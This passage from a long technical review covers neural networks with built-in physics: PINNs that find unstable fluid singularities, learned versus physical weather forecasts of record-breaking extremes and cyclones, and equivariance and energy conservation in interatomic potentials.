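- Transformed inputs give every output the required symmetry, with no need for a penalty in the loss.
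- A change of coordinates squeezes the infinite domain into a finite one, so the network does not have to cut the problem off at an arbitrary distance.
- A fixed factor multiplies the output and makes it die away at the right rate far from the centre.
- The requirement that the solution be smooth at the centre gives a formula for r, which is more robust than leaving r for training to find.

These are hard constraints, while the equation itself remains a soft one. Some of the knowledge came from early runs on two of the equations, which suggested that the solutions vanish faster near the centre than symmetry requires. The researchers built that into the next version and rewrote the equations to match, which made training more stable.

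Training also needed unusual precision, which the standard optimisers could not reach. The networks had at most tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, few enough for a full Gauss–Newton optimiser, which accounts for how all the numbers interact and would require too much computation for most networks. It reduced the largest residual to about 10⁻⁸ in roughly three hours on one graphics processor. For some solutions, a second network then learned to correct the errors left by the first.

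The search found new unstable singularities in three systems:

| System | Unstable solutions | Largest residual, including the stable solution |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF), a one-dimensional model of fluid equations | 2, one of them new | 10⁻¹³ for the stable and first unstable solutions, 10⁻⁷ for the second unstable one |
| Flow through a porous material | 3 | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
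| Boussinesq equations with a wall, closely related to the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity | 3, and an unconfirmed fourth | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Only the two best CCF solutions reached the limit set by rounding in double precision. An earlier PINN had reached about 10⁻³ on the Boussinesq equations. The new figures are also a stricter measure than a training loss, because they are the largest residuals on a dense grid of checking points.

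The result supports building knowledge into small, specialised systems. It is less clear how much each ingredient contributed, because the gains the researchers chart come from the optimiser and the second network. They stress that they are not offering PINNs as general-purpose solvers, and they make no claim about speed. For each system, a team of experts had to decide what knowledge to build in.

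### Why the candidates needed proof

A tiny residual shows that a candidate almost satisfies the equations at the points checked, in rounded arithmetic, but not that an exact solution exists nearby. For example, in *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) trained the same network several times on the porous-material equations, changing only the random starting weights. Every run reached a residual of about 10⁻⁶, yet any two solutions differed by about 10⁻⁴ on average and by up to 10⁻³ where the flow was steepest.

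The loss was again the cause, because large residuals in the steep region dominated training and hid the faint signal at the centre that determines r. Giving the steep region more weight made the problem worse. Wang, Léger and colleagues instead divided the residual by the local steepness, and separate runs then agreed to about 10⁻⁸. With further refinement, all three CCF solutions reached 10⁻¹³.

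They also confirmed a fourth unstable solution for the porous material, with r close to 0.2. Wang, Bennani and colleagues had fitted a simple formula to the values of r. It gives 0.18 for this case, which is not exact but was close enough to be a useful guide to where to look.

The final step is a computer-assisted proof, which strictly bounds every rounding error and shows that a true solution lies close to the candidate. This had already worked for a stable singularity. An earlier PINN found its shape, and Chen and Hou proved that the blow-up was real. When *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* appeared in September 2025, the proof for the first unstable CCF solution was still in preparation. Computer-checked proofs of blow-up in the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations followed in 2026, which the section on mathematical proof covers.

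Dividing the work this way is good for safety because the network only proposes a candidate, and a separate proof determines whether the candidate is accepted. The network can therefore be completely opaque, but few engineering problems justify the effort this method takes.

### Good orbits without Newton's law

A PINN can still return the wrong solution when the equation in its training loss is right. By contrast, the network in the first section's orbit experiment was trained without the equation and gave the right solutions, but it had not learned the law behind them.

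Vafa and colleagues used a transformer and a training set that were both large for such a simple problem. The model had 109 million adjustable numbers and trained on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true ones. After the further training on forces, the researchers used a formula-searching program to look for the law behind its answers.

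The program found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so it did not depend on the distance between the bodies. As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law every time, so the test was capable of finding it.

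They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A network that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but its wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so it had kept little beyond what was required for the training task. Huang and colleagues report a comparable case in a network that solves equations. Its predictions had an error of only about 10⁻⁷, but its internal formula, meant to describe how the system responds to a push at a single point, lacked the required symmetry and violated the boundary condition.

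Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who built Newton's laws of motion into a network and recovered the law of gravity from orbits. Liu and colleagues, in the 2026 reply described in the first section, showed that much less built-in knowledge may be enough. They traced part of the failure to the original transformer's use of 7,000 bins per coordinate. The network had learned only roughly which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a force that depends on distance. In smaller experiments, using 128 bins greatly improved the network's grasp of these distances, while widening the network helped little or did harm.

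Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of a shorter history. They tested how well a simple linear formula could read each quantity from the network's internal activity, where a score of 1 is perfect:

| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This result does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because it shows that the force is present inside the network, while they tested whether a network would use Newton's law on a new task. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler problem, with a single planet and a fixed sun.

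Liu and colleagues found that the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that represented forces, because a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two on prediction error would pick the one without Newton's law. They expect the force-based network to do better on motion unlike anything in its training data, where a fitted ellipse would not help, but they offer this as speculation.

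## Weather forecasting: learned models and physical models in record-breaking extremes

Liu and colleagues expected a network that represents forces to do better on unfamiliar motion than one that fits curves, but they did not test this. Weather forecasting offers a much larger test. Models that solve the equations of motion now run alongside models trained on past weather, and every year some places have heat, cold or wind beyond the local records in the training data. If a forecast underestimates a hurricane, people may stay in its path.

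### Three kinds of model

A numerical model calculates the weather from physical laws. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It makes a forecast in four steps:

1. Software combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. This estimate is the analysis.
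2. The model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each cell changes over a short time.
3. Simplified formulas add the effects of clouds, turbulence and other processes that are too small for the grid.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the date of the forecast.

ECMWF runs an ensemble of 50 such forecasts from slightly different starting states, and their spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is. HRES is ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast.

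GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and ECMWF's own AIFS replace steps 2 and 3 with a neural network. Both first train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2018 (*MAUSAM*, 2025). The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and in use each prediction becomes the input for the next. Such models run at least 10,000 times faster than numerical ones. ECMWF put AIFS into operation in February 2025 and announced an ensemble version that July (ECMWF, 2025).

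Neither network has the equations of motion built in, but both depend on them. ERA5 combines observations with an older version of the IFS, and the learned models still start from an IFS analysis. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS in 2026, it also had to adapt AIFS, and its *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that skill fell most in the Arctic. ECMWF is also testing a system that needs no analysis, described in its *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

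*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes NeuralGCM, a hybrid that keeps step 2 and learns step 3. An equation solver calculates the large-scale movement of air under gravity and the Earth's rotation. A neural network then estimates the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion in each column of air. The network can be trained while connected to the solver because the effect of any change in the network can be traced through the solver to the finished forecast. The solver's equations are used in every forecast, whereas the equation in a PINN's loss is used only during training.

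### Average skill

Researchers often score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, and E is the average over all such draws. Lower scores are better. The first term penalises forecasts far from y. The second rewards spread, so the score does not penalise an ensemble just for showing real uncertainty.

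*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to near-surface temperatures over land throughout 2022. In forecasts three days ahead, two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, beat the IFS ensemble by 17% and 25%. A standard statistical correction improved the IFS ensemble by 14%, so simple statistics can remove part of the gap.

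ECMWF's own figures are similar. According to Haiden (2026), the AIFS ensemble typically makes 10–20% fewer large temperature errors than the IFS ensemble five days ahead in winter outside the tropics, though it is not always better over Europe. But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles' wind speed forecasts from July to November 2025 and found the IFS substantially better at every range before statistical correction. ECMWF also credits a recent IFS upgrade with about 10% fewer large errors in temperature and wind. For everyday temperatures, a forecaster can reasonably start from a learned ensemble.

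### Beyond the record

Because averages contain few extremes, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) built the test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* entirely from records. For each grid cell on land and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

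The study compared HRES, a physical model, with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three learned models predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at nearly every range, and its lead was largest in short-range forecasts.

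| Type of record | Learned models | HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Too cool, increasingly so for larger records | Slightly too cool |
| Cold | Too warm, increasingly so for larger records | Nearly constant error, little bias |
| Wind | Too weak, increasingly so for larger records | Slightly too weak |

The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the old record. A model that could never forecast above the old record would be at least 1 °C too cool for a heatwave that broke it by 1 °C, and at least 5 °C too cool for one that broke it by 5 °C. The forecasts were therefore worst for the events for which warnings mattered most. The learned models also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement among several of them should give a forecaster little reassurance.

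In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer told Tandon (2026) that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the team, pointed out that the three learned models belong to an older generation that gives a single forecast instead of an ensemble.

### Records in ensemble forecasts

Wessel and colleagues argue that this difference makes the comparison unfair. Engineers train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C, and the local record is 38 °C. A forecast of 35 °C has a squared error of 25 either way, while a forecast of 40 °C has a squared error of 0 or 100, which averages 50. The best forecast by this measure is 35 °C, even though there is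 a 50% chance of a record. HRES simulates one physically possible outcome, so it can forecast 40 °C.

HRES had its largest lead in short-range forecasts, where the outcome is least uncertain and averaging should matter least, so averaging may not explain the whole lead. But the result for heat changed when Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles with ensembles. In the table, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not.

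| Ensemble, 2022 | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Heat records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The uncorrected IFS underestimated the chance of records, and the corrected version overestimated it. The learned ensembles' probabilities were close to right, which matters to anyone who issues warnings when the risk passes a set level. When London broke its July record in 2022, the temperature was above all 50 IFS forecasts made 12 and 36 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles, GenCast in particular, still gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the one observed.

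The result depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. These figures use ECMWF's analyses, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and the two have only 317,268 in common. When measured against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage on records, and at some hours the IFS did better. Wessel and colleagues then tested the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations, and both learned ensembles again did better than the IFS. Even so, 50–52% of the stations' records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. The hottest forecast in any of these ensembles is therefore not a reliable worst case.

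Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they train on the same data. The 2022 results are evidence against this for heat up to five days ahead, but they cover one year and provide no evidence about cold or wind. For heat 10 to 15 days ahead, *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found that learned models giving a single forecast still smoothed out the extremes, and that the IFS predicted a larger share of them than any learned model.

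### Training without the strongest cyclones

A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model's training data may contain plenty of similar temperatures from elsewhere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a model on tropical storms stronger than any in its training data.

They used FourCastNet, an earlier learned model that took little enough computing power to train repeatedly. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower central pressure, so the researchers removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This excluded a quarter of the training data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For comparison, they trained other copies on the full data, and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They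 tested every copy on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

The copies trained on strong storms forecast new ones fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the copies trained without strong storms, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already beyond their training range, these copies predicted that it would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, but every forecast from these copies began with Lee losing strength.

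All versions scored similarly on global weather, storm tracks and weaker cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the flaw. This error is especially serious for someone issuing warnings, because the forecast shows a moderate storm and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

The model's training data included storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, but temperature contrasts drive those storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones. Examples of strong tropical cyclones helped, even from another ocean. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the Western Pacific, the model still forecast 3 of 13 Category 5 storms there about as well as the version trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had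 occurred elsewhere. Forecasters therefore have reason to check whether the training data contain a similar event anywhere in the world before they rely on a learned model's forecast of a local record.

### Newer models and cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer ensembles on 178 cyclones. Of the 41 cyclones they could score from the 2025 season, WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's position better than the IFS ensemble in about 90%, and GenCast in 78%. Google DeepMind says in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

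Learned forecasts are still a better guide to a cyclone's path than to its strength. Both learned ensembles underestimated peak winds in the first part of the forecast, while the IFS stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analyses on average. The underestimate may be partly due to the training data, because ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds and the learned models' winds remained close to ERA5's even after further training on the analyses.

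The same caution applies to heavy rain. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm on the southern Alps in a day. ECMWF reports that both of its ensembles underestimated the peak. It adds that AIFS seemed to underestimate it more, probably in part because its grid is coarser, at 30 km instead of 9 km.

Chalumeau and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with withheld storms, so it remains unknown whether the newer models could forecast a cyclone stronger than any in their training data.

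### Balance between wind and pressure

Lack of physics might seem the obvious reason for FourCastNet's failure. Above the lowest layer of air, a tropical cyclone approximately obeys

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from the centre, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration of gravity, and f a measure of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the storm's rotation and the Earth's. A forecast of pressure therefore implies a wind speed, which should match the forecast wind.

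Sun and colleagues found that wind and pressure were in balance in ERA5, but not in FourCastNet's forecasts within about 200 km of a cyclone's centre. The strongest wind implied by the pressure was too far from the centre. A coastal flooding model that used both the wind and pressure forecasts would therefore have inconsistent inputs. But the fully trained version of FourCastNet was no better balanced than the version trained without strong storms, and it forecast the Category 5 cyclones far better. So the imbalance was probably not the main reason that training without strong storms led to poor forecasts of those cyclones, and Sun and colleagues warn that enforcing balance might not fix the problem.

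Newer models have learned at least part of the relationship between wind and pressure without a built-in rule. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the two in cyclone forecasts was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. Lower pressure therefore tends to go with stronger wind in these forecasts, but the correlation doesn't show whether the wind is right for a given pressure, which the equation tests.

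Adding physical knowledge to a learned model has had mixed results. In *FastNet* (2025), the training loss was changed to also penalise errors in how the weather changes from place to place. This removed a false honeycomb pattern from the wind implied by the pressure, but average error rose. By contrast, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that physical constraints substantially improved rain forecasts.

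### The growth of small errors

In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow rapidly at small scales and then spread to larger ones. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) looked for it in four ensembles: AIFS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over five days, but the ensembles had difficulty reproducing the rapid initial growth.

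The purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not pass it from small scales to large ones as the atmosphere does. NeuralGCM came closest to reproducing this transfer, which suggests that its equation solver helps, but it had too little energy in features smaller than about 600 km. The study used a single starting date.

It is debatable whether unrealistic growth of small errors makes forecasts worse. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examined a version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-hour steps. Small errors grew more realistically in this version than in those with longer steps, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. People who issue warnings can judge an ensemble more directly by checking whether events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.

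### Does the hybrid forecast extremes better?

There is little evidence that combining physics with machine learning improves forecasts of record-breaking extremes. Wessel and colleagues tested NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, on heat in 2020, using the temperature roughly 1.5 km up because the model does not predict temperature near the ground. NeuralGCM beat the IFS, a physical model, at most levels of unusual heat, but for records the difference was not statistically significant.

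*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) examined the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America. NeuralGCM captured the pattern two to six days ahead, but most forecasts made the peak a few degrees too cool. GraphCast's forecasts were also too cool. NeuralGCM missed the heatwave ten days ahead.

NeuralGCM has no clear advantage in long runs either. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025) compared it with ACE2, a fully learned model. Both matched or beat physical models on processes that last days to weeks but did poorly on cycles that last months or years.

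Nobody appears to have trained a hybrid model without the strongest cyclones, which would be the most direct test. Sun and colleagues wrote that NeuralGCM's ability to extrapolate still needed investigation. There is some reason to doubt that ability, because NeuralGCM's learned part handles the heat from condensing water, which powers cyclones. The built-in equations would still govern the large-scale winds, but the learned part might underestimate a storm stronger than any in its training data. The ensemble version's grid, at about 150 km, is also too coarse to represent a cyclone's core.

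In *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026), Zhang and Engelke say they are working on models that forecast extremes better, possibly hybrids. Until such models pass a test on withheld storms, forecasters have good reason to keep consulting both physical and learned ensembles, which ECMWF already provides.

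## Forces between atoms: does built-in symmetry still pay at scale?

Weather models differ in so many ways that the effect of their built-in physics is hard to isolate. Simulations of atoms allow a cleaner test because they have to obey two laws that are exactly true, and engineers can build in either law, both or neither.

### What a learned potential does

Chemists simulate molecules to learn, for example, how tightly a drug binds or how ions move through a battery. These simulations require the force on every atom. The usual way to calculate it from quantum mechanics is an approximation called density functional theory (DFT), which is slow. Doubling the number of atoms typically makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

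A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that imitates DFT. It can replace hours or days of computing with a fraction of a second, according to Liao, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *EquiformerV3*. The network takes the element and position of each atom and returns V, the potential energy of the whole group. The force on atom j, at position r_j, is

f_j = −∂V/∂r_j,

so it points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. In molecular dynamics, a program computes the forces, moves the atoms for about half a femtosecond (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) and repeats this, often millions of times. In geometry optimisation, it moves the atoms downhill until the forces vanish, which gives a stable shape.

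### Two exact laws

Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way and leaves its energy unchanged. A network that predicts forces f(x) from atomic positions x respects this symmetry if f(Rx) = R f(x) for any rotation R, a property called rotational equivariance.

Ordinary networks don't have this symmetry built in. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the example of ReLU, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to the arrow (1, 1) and then rotating the result by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), but rotating the arrow first gives (0, 0). Equivariant architectures allow only operations for which the order makes no difference, so the symmetry holds exactly for every input, including molecules unlike any in the training data.

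The other law is energy conservation. If atoms move around and return to where they started, the forces must have done no net work. Forces that a network obtains by differentiating V always satisfy this and are called conservative. But a network can also save time by outputting forces directly, without differentiating V. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, estimate that differentiation makes predictions two to three times slower and training about three times slower.

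A network can obey one law and break the other. Suppose a particle on a flat surface feels the force

f = (−ky, kx),

which pushes it anticlockwise around the origin. If the surface turns, the force turns with it, so the force is equivariant. Yet a particle that travels once around a circle of radius r gains an energy of 2πkr² from nowhere. The derivatives reveal the problem. If a force comes from an energy, the change of f_x with y must equal the change of f_y with x, and here one is −k and the other is k.

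### Learning symmetry from examples

Engineers who leave equivariance out of the architecture usually train on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, a form of data augmentation. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how well this works. They rotated a molecule, let the network predict the forces, and turned the forces back. A perfectly equivariant network would give the same answer for every rotation. In any other network the answers scatter, and a squared-error loss splits exactly into two parts:

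total loss = error of the average answer + scatter around the average.

In a force-predicting network called EScAIP, the scatter fell to about 0.1% of the loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, whether the network had one million or six million parameters. It later grew again when the training set had only 500 or 5,000 molecules, but not with larger sets. Shen and colleagues add that equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, so an unconstrained network may reach a lower loss in the same time. AlphaFold 3 also leaves out equivariance, as the next section describes.

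Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, looked for an effect on the scaling law. Their task was to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects, and they compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The best loss for a budget C was

- 1.03 / C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer;
- 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

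The exponents are equal within their uncertainty, so building in the symmetry lowered F but did not measurably change γ. The equivariant transformer's loss was about half as large at every budget, and the ordinary transformer would need roughly 13 times the computation to match it. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, so much of that advantage could disappear in practice. The equivariant transformer led by much more when data were scarce, but the ordinary one matched it after thousands of training passes on rotated copies of the data.

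In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a plain transformer on raw atomic coordinates, without built-in physics. Most potentials have a cutoff distance beyond which atoms do not directly affect each other, but this one had none. Its attention scores, which set how much the network's description of one atom draws on another, fell with distance roughly as 1/r² in the early layers, like electrical forces, and roughly as 1/r in later layers, like electrical energies. On artificial data with energies of 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, the falloff in attention came closer to the true power as the network and dataset grew.

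They also compared a transformer of one billion parameters with eSEN, an equivariant network of six million, using about the same training computation:

| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time per prediction (milliseconds) | 17 | 26 |

The transformer was faster and predicted energies slightly better, but its errors were 41% larger for forces, which molecular dynamics uses to move atoms. It learned the symmetry well but not perfectly. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated the molecules, the cosine similarity between the forces it should have predicted and those it did averaged over 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about eight degrees. The transformer also had some help from human knowledge, because its training data included rotated copies.

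### A gap that grows with scale

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reached a different conclusion about the exponent. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules, each of which the network saw once, and tested them on 27,000 others. All four predicted forces directly. They pass messages between nearby atoms, but differ in what the messages contain:

- The unconstrained network uses the positions of neighbouring atoms with no symmetry built in.
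- EGNN also uses arrows that rotate with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, which rotation does not change.
- eSEN uses higher-order tensors, which describe finer detail about directions than arrows can.

The table gives the exponents for computation and the losses that follow from the fits. One PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Network | Scaling exponent | Loss at 1 PFLOP | Loss at 100 PFLOPs |
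|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The unconstrained network's loss is about 1.3 times eSEN's at 1 PFLOP and about 4.4 times at 100 PFLOPs. GemNet-OC has a lower loss than eSEN until about 12 PFLOPs, after which eSEN's is lower, so a comparison at a single small compute budget would not have shown that eSEN does better at scale. If these trends continued, the unconstrained network would need more than 30,000 times as much computation to match eSEN's loss at 100 PFLOPs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that the exponents rose with the degree of symmetry when they measured hours of training instead of operations, so the pattern holds even when the slowness of equivariant code is taken into account.

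The advantage of built-in knowledge therefore grows with scale here, which is the opposite of what Sutton's essay predicts.

### Symmetry as a penalty

A soft constraint is a less demanding way to use the same knowledge. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a symmetry loss to the unconstrained network, which penalised its errors on five randomly rotated copies of every molecule. The network made slightly better use of its data, but the exponent relating loss to computation did not change. Processing six versions of each molecule takes about six times the computation. With an exponent of 0.142, the loss for the same amount of computation is about 30% higher than without the penalty.

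In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) applied a symmetry penalty to a transformer's internal representations instead of its predictions. A small second network learns how rotating a molecule should change the representation, and the loss penalises any departure from that. With one million training molecules, the force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained on rotated copies. After much longer training, larger versions performed about as well as established equivariant networks.

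The two results are compatible because Elhag and colleagues' penalty may lower F a good deal without changing γ. They did not fit an exponent for computation, and they gave both transformers the same number of passes through the data, although the penalty requires the network to process each molecule twice.

### Why the studies disagree

The tasks are very different, since colliding objects follow simpler rules than electrons do. The comparisons also differ. Brehmer and colleagues made their two transformers as similar as they could. Both had some geometry built in, because each moved every object as a rigid whole, and that may have narrowed the gap between them. The four networks in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study differ in much more than symmetry. None is a plain transformer, because training became unstable when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried to scale one up.

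The fitted scaling laws also may not hold at larger budgets. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks small enough for a single graphics processor. Extrapolated to the billion-parameter transformer's budget of about 85,000 PFLOPs, their fits would put an unconstrained network's loss about 25 times above eSEN's. Kreiman and colleagues found no gap close to that size, but their comparison put eSEN at a disadvantage because it had only six million parameters. If the best size for a network grows with the budget, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found, a much larger eSEN would have used the computation better. The obvious test is to fit scaling laws for a plain transformer and eSEN on the same molecules up to that budget, but nobody has published one yet.

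It is also puzzling that imperfect symmetry accounts for only about 0.1% of EScAIP's loss, while equivariant networks can have a loss several times lower than an unconstrained one. The likely explanation is that obeying the symmetry is not what helps most. There are three pieces of evidence for this:

- EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all equivariant, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Within eSEN, allowing higher-order tensors raised the exponent further.
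- Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averaged the unconstrained network's predictions over several rotations, which removes much of the scatter. This lowered F but left γ unchanged, and the benefit soon levelled off.
- A rotation has only three dimensions, while a molecule of 30 atoms has 90. The kernel regression formula in the first section, with s = 3, would raise the exponent for data only from 0.063 to 0.065 when the dimension falls from 90 to 87. The measured exponent for data rose from 0.31 in the unconstrained network to 0.75 in eSEN.

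So the growing advantage probably comes from the detailed geometric quantities that some equivariant networks compute. Those quantities are also built-in knowledge, but richer than the fact that forces rotate with the molecule. Building in that fact alone seems to add almost nothing to average accuracy.

### Simulations that heat themselves

Energy conservation is harder to do without. Bigi and colleagues trained two versions of a network called PET on liquid water, neither with built-in rotational symmetry. One calculated forces by differentiating a predicted energy, and the other predicted forces directly. The direct version was faster, but its force errors were about 30% larger.

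They then simulated water with no heat flowing in or out. The temperature fluctuated around its starting value with conservative forces, but with direct forces it rose by about seven degrees per picosecond, or every 2,000 steps of half a femtosecond. At that rate, water at room temperature would pass its normal boiling point in about ten picoseconds. With ORB, a general-purpose network that also predicts forces directly, the water heated ten times faster, although ORB had not been trained on this dataset.

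The underlying violation is tiny. Bigi and colleagues measured it with the derivative test from the earlier example, on a scale from 0 (fully conservative) to 1 (not conservative at all). The direct version of PET scored 0.004 and ORB scored 0.015, so a single prediction is nearly right, but the errors do not cancel out over thousands of steps.

The standard way to control temperature in a simulation is a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds. It works here only at a price:

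| Thermostat | Effect with direct forces |
|---|---|
| Gentle, acting on each atom | Water stays 13 degrees too hot with PET and 51 with ORB |
| Strong, acting on each atom | The average temperature is right, but with PET the molecules spread about five times too slowly |
| Strong, acting on all atoms together | The average is right to within about a degree, but with ORB hydrogen is 36 degrees too hot and oxygen 70 too cold |

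In the last case, the correction meets its formal requirement but fails to serve its purpose. A chemist who checked only the average temperature would see nothing wrong, even though no real sample of water could stay in such a state. Slow spreading is also a serious drawback because the simulation has to run longer to gather the same information, which cancels out the speed advantage of using direct forces.

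Geometry optimisation has a related problem. Directly predicted forces need not come from any energy, so there may be no energy minimum to reach, and the forces can keep pushing the atoms around a loop. The more accurate direct networks did find stable shapes for water, but the search was more sensitive to the choice of method.

Energy conservation is also harder to teach a network than rotational symmetry. Engineers can rotate a molecule to make a new training example, but no similar change to the input teaches a network to conserve energy. Testing for conservation directly requires the derivative of every force with respect to every coordinate, which is slow to compute for large systems. Bigi and colleagues expect the violations to shrink as networks become more accurate, but they recommend against relying on direct forces alone.

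### Direct forces first, conservative forces afterwards

Their remedy is to train a network first to predict forces directly, which is fast, and then for a shorter time with conservative forces, which are computed by differentiating the network's predicted energy. The finished network was as accurate as one trained with conservative forces throughout, and needed much less training time.

It can also keep both kinds of output for use in simulations. The program moves the atoms with direct forces and applies a correction from the conservative forces every eighth step. If a conservative prediction takes twice as long as a direct one, the average time per step rises by a factor of

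1 + (2 − 1)/8 = 1.125.

In practice the slowdown was about 20%. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation.

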